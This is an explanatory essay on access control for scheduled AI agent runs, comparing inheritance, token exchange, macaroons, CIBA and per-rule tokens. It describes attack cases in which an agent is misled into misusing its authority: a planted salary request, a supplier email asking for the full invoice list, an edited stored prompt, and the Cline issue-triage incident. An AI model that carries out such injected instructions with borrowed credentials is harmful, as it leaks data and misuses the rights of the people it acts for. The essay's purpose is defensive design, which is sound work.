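Suppose someone in IT builds an agent for the finance department and connects it through their own account, as Copilot Studio's maker credentials allow. That account can also open the payroll database. Every Friday, the agent works through a shared sheet of requests. If a junior employee adds a request on Wednesday for everyone's salary, the agent may use the account's access to provide the figures on Friday.

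The junior employee has gained the maker's right to read payroll. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses a similar salary request to define the problem. With **R** as the set of permitted combinations, an agent acts as a confused deputy when

(user, database) ∉ **R**, but (agent, database) ∈ **R**

Comparing the request with the junior employee's own rights would reveal the problem. The database can't make that comparison because the credential identifies the agent's maker. The platform would have to save the requester's name on Wednesday and look up that person's rights on Friday. It can't do this if people use the agent without signing in, because it doesn't know who they are.

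According to Microsoft, Copilot Studio shows a warning when a maker switches a tool to their own credentials. Microsoft's security software also includes ready-made searches for published agents that use makers' credentials. These controls find a risky setup, but they don't identify the scheduled run in which somebody exploited it.

Microsoft's other searches would probably miss the forgotten invoice job. One finds published agents that have been dormant for 30 days, but this job runs every week. Another finds agents whose owners' accounts have been disabled, but the employee has only changed departments.

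### A trigger that accepts outside text

Some runs start when an email arrives or, as with Claude Code's GitHub triggers, when something happens in a code repository. An outsider may then control both when the run starts and part of what it reads. Even without an account at the company, the outsider can use any permission they can get the model to exercise.

Authenticating the trigger doesn't help much. If the invoice job started whenever a supplier replied, the platform could correctly confirm that a real email had reached the right mailbox, but this wouldn't establish that the run's resulting action was legitimate. A useful check has to examine that action, such as by comparing the recipient and attachment with the invoice, or take into account that the run has read outside text.

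A 2026 case shows how much such a trigger can put at risk. Cline is a coding agent distributed through npm, a public registry of software packages. Snyk, a security company, reports that Cline's developers added an AI system in December 2025 to sort the issues, such as bug reports, that people filed on GitHub. The researcher Adnan Khan reported a vulnerability to Cline on 1 January and published his findings on 9 February. Cline fixed it within 30 minutes of publication.

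In the attack Snyk describes, an outsider who can only file bug reports obtains three of Cline's publishing tokens. The tokens would give the outsider the maintainers' right to publish software, which the outsider would use to release a malicious update. Snyk's timeline also includes suspicious failures in Cline's nightly jobs between 31 January and 3 February, before the fix.

Cline replaced its credentials on 10 February and again the next day, but it failed to revoke one npm token properly. On 17 February an unauthorized party used a compromised npm token to publish a new version of Cline, according to OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026). Installing that version also installed OpenClaw. The version stayed available for about eight hours, The Hacker News (2026) reported, and Cline found no malicious behaviour in it.

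This is only a partial example of a confused deputy. The AI system was open to outside text, but in the final step a person used a compromised token to publish the release, rather than a scheduled run publishing it on an outsider's instructions. Cline has since moved its npm publishing to OpenID Connect, which lets a release job prove its identity without a stored token. That removes a token attackers could steal, but an outsider who gained control of the release job could presumably still publish through it.

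### A stored prompt that somebody else can edit

A colleague who can edit the saved prompt can exploit the run more directly. If the colleague adds "and send a copy of the invoice list to this address" on Wednesday, the agent follows the addition as part of its assignment on Friday. Through the run, the colleague can use the employee's permissions to read the invoices and send mail from the employee's mailbox.

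The employee's account, token and approvals are unchanged, so a check on any of them passes. The platform could detect the edit by comparing the prompt with the version the employee last approved. It could then hold the run until the employee accepts the new text or the colleague supplies their own account.

AWS EventBridge Scheduler has separate permissions for changing, viewing and deleting a schedule, so a company can restrict who makes edits. But if the agent loads its instructions from a shared document at the start of each run, anyone who can edit the document can redirect the agent without changing the schedule.

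### Why the current caller is not enough

Abadi and Fournet (2003), in *Access Control based on Execution History*, studied the same weakness in Java and in Microsoft's .NET system. Both used stack inspection, which looks at the pieces of code that are in the middle of a call and normally allows only the rights they all share. This protects a trusted library when untrusted code calls it. It fails if the untrusted code has already finished:

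1. A trusted program, A, calls an untrusted plug-in, B, to get the name of a temporary file.
2. B returns the name of the password file instead, and its call ends.
3. A calls a trusted function, C, to delete the file.

By step 3, only A and C are still active. Both have permission to delete files, so the deletion goes ahead even though B chose the file.

Another of their examples is even closer to a stored prompt. Untrusted code creates a task containing the name of a file to delete, and a trusted program later starts it. The trusted program can't look inside the task and may have no indication that starting it deletes anything. In a scheduled run, the second step may come days after the first, triggered only by the clock.

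Abadi and Fournet's alternative, history-based access control, takes into account all the code that has run. Each piece of code has a fixed set of rights, *S*, and the program has a set of current rights, *R*. Whenever a piece of code runs, the system updates the current rights:

*R*(new) = *R*(old) ∩ *S*

The rights B lacks don't come back automatically when B finishes, so the deletion in step 3 fails. Trusted code can restore them, but it should first check what B returned.

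To apply this to an agent, the platform could treat each text the agent reads as if it were code with its author's rights. Suppose a supplier's message carries only the right to read that supplier's invoices and to email that supplier:

| What the run has just read | Rights it still has |
|---|---|
| The employee's instruction | Read all invoices; email all suppliers |
| A reply from supplier A | Read A's invoices; email A |
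| A reply from supplier B | None |

Supplier A's request for the full list would fail, but so would most of the reminders. Pistoia, Banerjee and Naumann make the same objection, that history-based access control is safe but may block authorized code. The platform could restore the lost rights between suppliers if it could confirm that the last reply had no effect on the agent's plans, but that is much harder to confirm for a page of prose than for a file name. Handling each reply in a separate session would avoid the problem.

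The platform also has to keep this history between sessions. In Abadi and Fournet's design, a new thread starts with its parent's current rights, including any reductions. Under the same rule, a scheduled run would start with the rights its creating session still had, after any reductions for what that session had read. If the agent read a supplier's website on Monday and then wrote the prompt for Friday's run, that run would start with reduced rights. A platform that gives every run the employee's full rights discards this history.

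Abadi and Fournet acknowledge that their method tracks which code has run but not where data goes. An email could therefore reduce an agent run's rights even if it didn't affect the model's output.

In Gallo's model, each step in a chain that starts with the original request must prove that it continues the previous step, and it can pass on only rights it received. So if a user asks an agent only to summarize a document, the agent can't delete files, even if the document contains instructions to do so. But the invoice job starts with permission to read the list and send mail, so sending the list to a supplier may still fall within the original rights. Gallo also doesn't specify when a program may start a new chain on its own authority, and a misled agent might wrongly treat the supplier's request as its own work.

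### Requests that carry their own authority

Hardy's answer was to use capabilities, which are unforgeable references that identify an object and give their holder the right to use it. The compiler would have one capability for the statistics file, and each user would supply another for the debugging output. A user without access to the billing file would have no capability to supply for it, and supplying only its name would not let the compiler write to it.

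For the invoice job, the accounting system could issue a capability for each supplier, covering only that supplier's invoices and email address. A supplier who wanted the full list would have to send a capability for it, which Thursday's email doesn't contain.

An owner can disable a capability held by a job that waits days or weeks, without having to take it back, if they plan for this when they hand it out. Miller and colleagues explain that the owner can give the job a capability for a go-between that forwards requests to the real object. When the owner switches off the forwarding, the capability becomes useless to the run and to anyone the run has shared it with.

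#### If the run keeps a broad token

The protection fails if the run also keeps a general token for the accounting system. The agent can then use that token to open the list named in the supplier's email, much as the compiler opened the billing file. Miller and colleagues give a similar warning about a program that tries every credential it has until one works.

Common agent software leaves this problem to the developer. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* ("capability" here means a tool the agent can use, not a right to one object), Mellafe Zuvic (2026) audited the public code of LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex, and a toolkit from the payments company Stripe. By default, all three limit which tools or actions are available, but none has a mandatory check that the account or amount the model chose is authorized.

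To demonstrate this, Mellafe Zuvic used a fixed command in place of a misled model's output. The command was to replace a merchant's payout account with an attacker's. LangChain carried it out in a simulated payment system. ScopeGate, Mellafe Zuvic's own program, refused the same command because the attacker's account wasn't on a list of verified accounts.

ScopeGate also refused all 48 commands in a set designed to get past it, although an earlier version had accepted "not a number" as a payment amount. The protection depends on the model being unable to change the list of accounts. If the agent could add an account it had read about in an email, the attacker could again choose which account the agent acts on.

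#### If one right is too wide

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) measured how much one unnecessary right can matter. In the paper's system, each agent receives a capability that specifies a purpose, types of data, operations and destinations. An agent can pass some of this authority to another agent but can't add to it. The researchers tested 45 attacks, divided equally among sending data to an outside destination, giving another agent extra rights, and acting after the user had cancelled the task.

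With narrow capabilities, the system blocked all 45 attacks, as its rules were designed to do. Adding one outside destination to the original grant "for convenience" let 30 of the attacks succeed. The system still blocked the other 15, which tried to act after cancellation, because cancelling a capability also cancels every capability derived from it.

In a separate comparison, DelegateGuard refused all five late actions, while a fixed list of allowed destinations let them all through because their destinations were still on the list.

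Even a narrow capability doesn't control what the agent writes. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that if an outsider can read an approved destination, a system that ignores the content and volume of messages cannot block every run that sends a secret there. Such a system makes the same decision for a harmless message as for one containing the secret.

In another test, a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, ran 45 attacked workflows. Without protection, 38 leaked data. With DelegateGuard, nine did, all of them code reviews in which the agent was allowed to post a comment that outsiders could read. In a related test with scripted agents, a filter that blocked any message containing the secret stopped every leak but let only 20% of the legitimate tasks finish. Most of those tasks required sending sensitive information to someone entitled to it.

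The Friday reminders have the same weakness as the code reviews, because the run must be able to email suppliers, who are all outsiders. A capability limited to supplier A's address stops the run from emailing strangers, but the message to A could still contain supplier B's invoices. To prevent that, the session that writes to A must not have access to information about B.

### AWS's source conditions

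AWS has a defence against one kind of confused deputy in EventBridge Scheduler, where each timed job uses the permissions of a role. Because the scheduler serves many customers, if a company's role trusts it without further conditions, another customer might be able to get the scheduler to use that role for their own job.

AWS's *Confused deputy prevention in EventBridge Scheduler* recommends adding two conditions to the role:

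- `aws:SourceAccount` requires the request to come from a particular AWS account.
- `aws:SourceArn` requires it to come from a particular group of schedules.

AWS checks these conditions when the scheduler tries to assume the role, so a request for someone else's schedule fails even though the scheduler is trusted. In Gallo's terms, the conditions add a small part of *ℓ* to the decision, namely where the schedule belongs.

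The conditions can't restrict a role to one schedule, because AWS requires customers to name a schedule group. If a company keeps its invoice and payroll schedules in the same group, the conditions can't stop the invoice schedule from using the payroll role. The company can fix this by putting the two schedules in separate groups and naming the right group in each role.

The conditions also don't cover anything the agent reads. On Friday the invoice schedule is in the right account and the right group, so the scheduler gets the role and starts the agent. The agent then opens the supplier's message and could send out the invoice list, even though both conditions worked as AWS intended.

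## Giving the run less authority than the session that created it

The simplest option is to let Friday's run inherit everything the creating session had, including the employee's connected accounts, permissions and saved approvals. The alternatives are to give the run a narrow share of that authority, give the agent its own identity, or ask the employee again on Friday.

### The case for full inheritance

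The employee asked for the reminders and is allowed to send all forty by hand. A run with the same authority can't do anything at the company that the employee couldn't. If the employee trusts the agent with this access on Monday, it isn't obvious why the agent should have less access for the same job on Friday.

Inherited access also makes the run more likely to finish. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* points out that an agent works out its steps as it goes, so its plan is often incomplete when the user hands over the task. If a supplier's address is missing, an agent with full access can look in the company directory or in old correspondence, while an agent with a short list of permissions has to stop. In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) consider it infeasible to list every operation an agent may need. They prefer to reuse a company's existing rules, for example by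 letting an assistant inherit an employee's access to documents. The company then has only one set of rules to maintain.

When a run uses the employee's account, an investigator can also at least see from the log whom to ask about what happened. That isn't possible when the log shows only a shared API key, and Otsuka and colleagues report that 45.6% of organizations run agents on shared keys.

Narrower permissions also mean more permission requests for the user. South warns that people who face too many of these prompts start approving them by reflex. If an employee widens a narrow grant every week without reading the request, it may protect the company no better than a broad one.

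### Consent to a session and consent to later runs

These arguments assume that the employee decided what the later runs could do. But when the employee agreed to the agent's access on Monday, they were watching and could have stopped it if it opened the wrong file. That is different from agreeing to the same access every Friday, when nobody is watching.

The gap is widest if the agent created the schedule. Suppose the employee only asked the agent to "make sure suppliers pay on time", and the agent decided on its own to create a weekly job. The employee may never have seen the job's permissions or had a chance to refuse any of them. Surapani and colleagues argue that each important action should be traceable to a person, stay within what that person delegated, and be open to challenge afterwards. They find that few documented deployments reliably do all three. A run that inherits the session's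 permissions may be traceable to the employee and still go beyond what the employee delegated.

When the run uses the employee's account, its records are weaker evidence of responsibility than they seem. If the run sends the invoice list to a stranger, the log shows that the employee sent it, but not whether the employee, the agent or somebody who misled the agent chose to do so. South therefore recommends that the employee delegate authority to the agent instead of letting it impersonate them, so that the record also names the agent.

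The argument from reliability is stronger, because narrow permissions do cause failures. But a run with enough permissions to avoid those failures is also less likely to stop when it should. After Wednesday's transfer, for example, a run that inherits all of the session's permissions keeps sending the unwanted reminders.

An employee can still knowingly grant broad permissions. Someone who reads a clear list of permissions and approves them for every Friday until the end of the year has consented to those runs. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* recommends showing the user such limits at approval and recording the approved version, so that later checks enforce the same policy.

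### How much the job needs

The permissions a job needs depend on how the agent does it. To find suppliers' addresses, the agent could search the employee's old mail, which requires access to the mailbox. It could also take them from the invoice list, which it has to read anyway. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* treats this as a choice between plans. Among the plans that do the task well enough, the agent should look for a plan π such that

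A(π) ⊆ G

where A(π) is the set of permissions the plan requires and G is the set the user has granted. Software that only trims unused permissions from the first plan would leave the mailbox access in place, because that plan does use it.

The survey suggests authorizing some limited exploration first and asking separately for any access beyond the current grant. This suits a scheduled job because the session that creates the job can do the exploring. On Monday, with the employee present, the agent could try the job, settle on a plan and list the access the plan needs. The employee could then approve that list for the Friday runs.

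### A token that names both the employee and the agent

Token exchange, the OAuth standard by Jones and colleagues, lets a platform trade one token for another with less access. For the reminders it could work like this:

1. The platform sends the authorization server a token for the employee (the subject) and a token for the agent (the actor).
2. The platform specifies where it wants to use the new token and for what, here the mail service and sending mail.
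3. The server checks both tokens. The employee's token may have a `may_act` field that lists who may act for the employee, and the server can use it to turn away any other agent.
4. The server returns a token with the employee in the `sub` field and the agent in the `act` field. In one of the standard's examples, the new token lasts one minute.

If the platform sends only the employee's token, delegation is impossible and the new token identifies only the employee. Even if the platform sends both tokens, the server determines whether the new token identifies both parties.

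A careless request can produce a token with more access than the job needs. If the platform requests "read" and "send" for both the accounting system and the mail service, the token covers all four combinations, including reading the employee's mail. The platform can avoid this by making two separate token exchanges, one for reading accounting data and one for sending mail.

The invoice agent may also hand the finished reminders to a mail agent. The new token can then name the mail agent as the current actor and keep the invoice agent's name inside that entry as history. This history helps an investigator afterwards, but under the standard the mail service must ignore it when deciding whether to allow a request.

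By Friday, Monday's access token has expired, so the platform needs a way to get a subject token without the employee. It can keep the employee's broad refresh token and make the exchange each week. This limits a thief who breaks into the run to the narrow token, but someone who breaks into the platform can still steal the broad refresh token. Alternatively, the platform can make the exchange on Monday and ask for a refresh token that carries only the narrow access. Jones and colleagues allow this, though they expect servers not to issue refresh tokens in most exchanges. If the server does issue one, the platform could then discard the broad token.

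The drawback of the second method is that an exchange doesn't tie the new token closely to the old one, and the standard doesn't require a server to cancel one when it cancels the other. If the employee revoked the original token on Thursday, the run might still be able to send mail with the narrow token on Friday.

McGuinness proposes a more consistent way to fill in these fields. In the invoice example, `client_id` would identify the platform, `sub` the employee and `act.sub` the invoice agent. Without `act.sub`, requests from different agents that the platform runs for the same employee could look alike. The proposal also adds a field for the kind of actor, so a service could apply different rules to an AI agent and a human assistant. The proposal is an individual's draft from April 2026, not an agreed IETF standard.

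### Requests that describe the permitted action

A scope such as "send mail" can't restrict the mail to particular suppliers. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell's *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* adds a field for such limits, `authorization_details`. In its main example, a program asks to pay 123.50 euros into Merchant A's account, and the user consents only to that payment.

A request for the Friday job might have two entries:

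- Read unpaid invoices in the accounting system.
- Send messages to suppliers on the invoice list.

The entries have to stay separate because every action listed in an entry applies to every kind of data listed there. A single entry that listed reading and sending as actions, and invoices and messages as data, would again allow the run to read mail.

The company can't add such limits by itself. Each service defines the fields it accepts, and the authorization server must refuse a request that contains a field it doesn't recognize. The employee can't use a field to limit recipients unless the mail provider supports one. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) points out that the standard also doesn't define metadata for describing each type of request, so developers have to agree on the details in advance. The draft would let programs look up these descriptions and add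 standard error messages for requests with too little authorization. An unattended run that received such an error could at least report which permission it lacked.

Comparing two detailed requests is also difficult because "write" may include "read" in one service but not in another, so a server can't just compare the words. Lodderstedt and colleagues leave the comparison to each service. To limit the run to the overlap of old and current rights, a scheduler would need separate logic for each service it used.

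Even a well-written limit can disappear between the user's approval and the service. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a user who allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. The software records the restriction correctly but then issues a credential with a general permission to send mail. The mail service finds the credential valid and would deliver the summary to Bob as well. To prevent this, the system has to satisfy

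α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

Here P is the policy the user approved, M(P) is the set of credentials and checks that implement it, and E is the set of effects those controls allow. The function α translates those effects into the policy's terms, and ⟦P⟧ is what the policy permits. The general mail credential fails the test because it allows a message to Bob, which is outside ⟦P⟧. The company would have to enforce the recipient limit at the mail service or before the request reaches it.

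### Macaroons

With token exchange, the platform must contact the authorization server each time it needs a narrower token. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduces a credential that any holder can narrow without contacting anyone. A macaroon contains a list of limits, called caveats, and the service accepts a request only if it meets all of them.

The design relies on HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with a message to produce a short code. Nobody can compute the code without the key, and the code doesn't reveal the key. Suppose the mail service has a secret key K and creates a macaroon with three caveats:

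s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "action is send")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "recipient is a listed supplier")

s₃ = HMAC(s₂, "date is before 1 January")

The macaroon contains the identifier, the three caveats and only the last code, s₃. To add a fourth caveat, the holder computes its code with s₃ as the key, then replaces s₃ with the new code. To remove the date limit, the holder would need s₂, which can't be worked out from s₃. The mail service has K, so it can recompute the chain and detect any change.

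The platform could store this macaroon and make a copy each Friday with one more caveat, "time is before 10:00 today". The run would receive only the copy. Anyone who stole the copy could email the listed suppliers only until 10:00, and the service would not need to issue a new token to enforce that limit.

The restriction binds only a holder who has no broader credential. Adding a caveat to a copy of a macaroon doesn't weaken the original, so the platform can still use the stored macaroon until January. For the restriction to bind the platform, it would have to discard the stored macaroon, along with any earlier one the mail service had issued for the whole mailbox.

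#### A caveat that another system has to confirm

A caveat can also require fresh proof from a third party. The company could use this to make the reminders depend on the employee still working in finance:

1. On Monday the platform creates a new secret key and adds a caveat that only the personnel system can satisfy. The caveat contains the key in two encrypted forms, one for the personnel system and one for the mail service.
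2. On Friday the platform sends the personnel system its part of the caveat.
3. If the employee still works in finance, the personnel system uses the key to sign a proof, which may last only minutes or seconds.
4. The platform sends the mail service both the macaroon and the proof, and the service checks them together.

After Wednesday's transfer, the personnel system would refuse at step 3 and no reminders would go out. The mail service needs no connection to the personnel system, but the reminders would also fail whenever the personnel system was down.

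Macaroons have practical drawbacks. Verifying a macaroon requires K, so only the service that issued it can verify it. In slides on using macaroons with OAuth, Madden (2024) shows that ordinary OAuth fields such as scope and expiry can serve as caveats, but gives the lack of a standard as a reason not to use macaroons. Macaroons are also hard to revoke. South points out that if holders have passed on narrowed copies without contacting the issuer, there is no clear way to send a cancellation down the chain.

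South suggests limiting the number of times a credential works, so that late revocation does less harm. A limit of forty emails would suit the Friday job, but the mail service would have to keep one count for all copies of the credential. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a user who wants one item but gets two, because two purchasing agents each buy the one they are allowed.

### Delegation that the company can change at any time

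Ibrahim and Li keep the limits out of the token altogether. Their system stores each delegation as a relationship in a central database, which it consults whenever an agent asks for access. For a folder of invoices, the rule is roughly:

agents that may read = agents active in this folder's area ∩ agents delegated by a permitted reader

If the company removes the employee's access to the folder, the agent loses access at the next check, and nobody has to find and cancel a token. If a promotion gives the employee the right to approve payments, the agent gets that right only if somebody places its session in the area that covers payments.

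A delegation in this system can expire at a set time or apply only under a condition, such as when the agent runs inside the company's network. The company can also limit how far agents can pass it on, or require several people to approve it. The system also allows full delegation without conditions, which Ibrahim and Li compare to impersonation.

The design works only where services check the database. Ibrahim and Li assume one trusted domain that all the agents can reach. An outside mail provider that accepts an ordinary OAuth token would not check the database, so the company would have to do so before the request left its own systems.

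### An identity of the agent's own

The company could instead run the reminders as the finance department's work, from the agent's own account. That account might have permission to read unpaid invoices and send mail from an accounts address, so the run wouldn't use anyone's personal mailbox.

This extends the service account that companies have long used for programs. South considers it the most likely pattern for companies in the near term, with details such as the agent's model, provider and version added to the account. Microsoft Entra Agent ID and a similar product from Okta are meant to let companies find, approve and audit agents much as they do human users. These systems are proprietary and do not work well together, so an agent that uses several companies' services may need several identities.

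The account can use a short-lived identity document instead of a stored password or API key. With SPIFFE, a standard for identifying running software, the company's infrastructure checks the program, issues the document and renews it automatically. This works best inside one company, because an outside service can't inspect the infrastructure that checked the agent. Otsuka and colleagues add that such a document proves which process is running, but not what the process will do. If somebody rewrote the agent's instructions on Thursday, the process could still prove the same identity on Friday.

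The main danger is broad rights that stay in place between runs. If the finance team later used the same account to reconcile payments and prepare reports, each job would add permissions, and the Friday reminder run could use all of them. There may also be too many accounts for anyone to review. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million non-human identities in companies, which found 144 for every human identity.

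South gives the example of an agent that spends weeks setting up a new employee's equipment, accounts and benefits. The agent needs an identity that lasts as long as the work, but an attacker who took over that identity could misuse several company systems for just as long. Cancelling one token would not be enough, because the attacker could use the identity to obtain another. South therefore recommends removing the identity from every connected system and transferring or closing anything it owns.

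A proposed extension to SCIM, the standard many companies use to manage accounts, would give each agent a record with its own owners and group memberships. When the employee moved, the company could make the successor the owner, so the records would still name someone responsible for the scheduled job. Ibrahim and Li agree that an agent should have its own identity, but they argue that it should have no rights of its own and should act only under a user's delegation.

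### Asking the absent employee

Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) leaves the decision until Friday. The run could read the invoices under a narrow permission of its own, draft the reminders, and then ask for permission to send them:

1. The platform sends the authorization server a request that identifies the employee and describes the action.
2. The server sends a prompt to the employee's phone.
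3. The employee approves or refuses.
4. The platform learns the answer. In "poll" mode it keeps asking the server, in "ping" mode the server notifies it that an answer is ready, and in "push" mode the server sends it the full result.

The prompt can include a message explaining the request, which South considers useful when the user gave the original instruction long before. The platform can also attach the fields from `authorization_details`. These fields matter more than the message if somebody has misled the agent, because a message about "forty invoice reminders" could fail to mention an attachment. A service that enforces the approved recipients and content doesn't have to rely on the agent's description.

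Unlike a narrower token, asking on Friday reminds the employee that the job exists. After the transfer, the employee would see the request and could refuse it. But if the employee were on a plane, the suppliers would hear nothing until somebody answered.

The number of requests matters as well. Separate approval for forty emails a week would produce

40 × 52 = 2,080

prompts a year, and the employee would soon stop reading them. One request for the whole batch would produce 52. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* favours grouping related operations in this way, and reusing an approval as long as its conditions still hold.

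South suggests asking only about unusual actions, such as a message to a new supplier. That would spare the employee most of the prompts, but it would also remove the reminder that the job exists. The Friday emails would look the same after the transfer as before it, so they wouldn't trigger a prompt.

Otsuka and colleagues conclude that CIBA can't keep up with agents that act on their own. That seems right for another of South's examples, an advertising agent that may make hundreds of changes in seconds. The conclusion is less convincing for a job that needs approval once a week, where the difficulty is finding the right person at the right time.

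### IFTTT and tokens for a single rule

People were giving unattended programs broad access before AI agents became common. IFTTT ("If This Then That") runs rules such as "if there is a smoke alarm, turn off my oven". No language model chooses the action, but the platform holds users' OAuth tokens and acts while they are away. At the time of *Decentralized Action Integrity for Trigger-Action IoT Platforms* (Fernandes, Rahmati and colleagues, 2018), IFTTT had 11 million users and 54 million rules, which it ran about a billion times a month.

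Fernandes and colleagues briefly surveyed seven such platforms and tested what IFTTT's tokens could do. IFTTT offered no rule for deleting files from Google Drive, because it considered deletion too risky, but its Google Drive token still allowed it. Other tokens could replace the software on a Particle chip or turn off video surveillance in a MyFox smart home. The researchers aimed to show that the risk existed, not to examine every service. They attribute the excess access to platforms that request broad scopes and to services that offer nothing narrower.

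A thief who broke into IFTTT could therefore have used the tokens for actions that no user's rule contained, and IFTTT's menu of permitted actions would not have prevented it. Similarly, if an agent platform hides a "delete" tool from the model but keeps a token that can delete, anyone who steals the token can still delete.

Fernandes and colleagues built an alternative in which the cloud platform receives a separate token for each rule:

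1. The user connects each service once. A small program on the user's own device stores a "transfer token" for it, which the cloud platform never receives.
2. When the user creates a rule, the program uses the transfer token to get a token for that rule's action and sends it to the platform. The user sees no new permission prompt.
3. When the triggering event happens, the service where it happened signs a record of it.
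4. The platform sends the rule's token and the signed record to the service that has to act. That service checks that the event was recent, that nobody has altered the data, and that the token covers the action.

An attacker who took over the platform could run only the actions in users' existing rules, and only after the event that triggers each one. In the researchers' tests, these checks added less than 15 milliseconds to each rule's running time and reduced throughput by 2.5%. Each rule needed less than 3.5 kilobytes of extra storage. Every participating service would have to support the new tokens, but Fernandes and colleagues wrote a library that lets developers add that support with one line of code.

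For the invoice job, the accounting system could sign a record that a certain supplier's invoice is overdue, and the mail service could accept one reminder to that supplier. This works well when the reminder follows a fixed template. If the agent writes its own text, the token still limits the kind of action and perhaps the recipient, but not everything the message contains.

Fernandes and colleagues were able to leave out the permission prompt because a person creates each rule in a program they trust. If an agent could create rules in that program, it could get a new token for each one without the employee seeing any request. A platform that copied this design would need to show the employee every schedule the agent created before the program issued a token for it.

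### What standards bodies recommend

South's OpenID Foundation paper of October 2025 is the clearest of these documents about inheritance. It recommends delegation and narrow permissions, but acknowledges that setting a flexible agent's permissions in advance conflicts with least privilege, because nobody knows exactly what the agent will need. It proposes that a person set general limits, such as a budget or a list of approved recipients, and that ordinary software enforce them.

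The IETF's published standards leave more of the choice to the companies that use them. Token exchange supports both impersonation and delegation, and Jones and colleagues suggest narrow scopes and short token lifetimes to reduce the risk of abuse in either case. Newer IETF work deals with agents more directly but was unfinished in April 2026. Otsuka and colleagues describe one draft that combines existing standards into a design for agent identity but still lacks important security sections.

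According to Otsuka and colleagues, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had published a concept paper on agent identity with five areas of focus but no guidance on implementation. A company setting up the Friday job that spring could find general direction there, but no recommended configuration.

### The options applied to the Friday reminders

The table assumes that each option works as described and that nobody cancels the job after Wednesday's transfer. "Stolen credential" means the one a thief could take from the run, not any broader ones the platform may hold.

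| Option | Who appears as the actor | What a stolen credential permits | After the job change | What breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full inheritance | The employee | Anything the session's token for that service allows | The reminders continue, and the run may gain the employee's new rights | Little, until the employee loses access the job needs |
| Token exchange with detailed limits | The agent, acting for the employee | Sending mail to listed suppliers until the token expires | The reminders continue unless the server checks the employee's role | Emails to new suppliers, and any limit the mail service doesn't support |
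| Macaroon with a personnel check | Whoever the mail service linked to the macaroon | Sending mail to listed suppliers until ten o'clock, with a valid proof | The reminders stop | Every reminder, if the personnel system is down |
| The agent's own account | The agent | Everything the account may do, including rights for other jobs | The reminders continue as the department's work | Any step that needs a user's personal access |
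| CIBA request each Friday | The agent or the employee, depending on the token | The batch the employee approved that day | The employee receives a request and can refuse it | The reminders, if nobody answers |
| Token for one rule | The employee, through the platform | One kind of email, and only with a signed record of an overdue invoice | The reminders continue until somebody deletes the rule | Messages that don't fit the rule, and services without support for such tokens |
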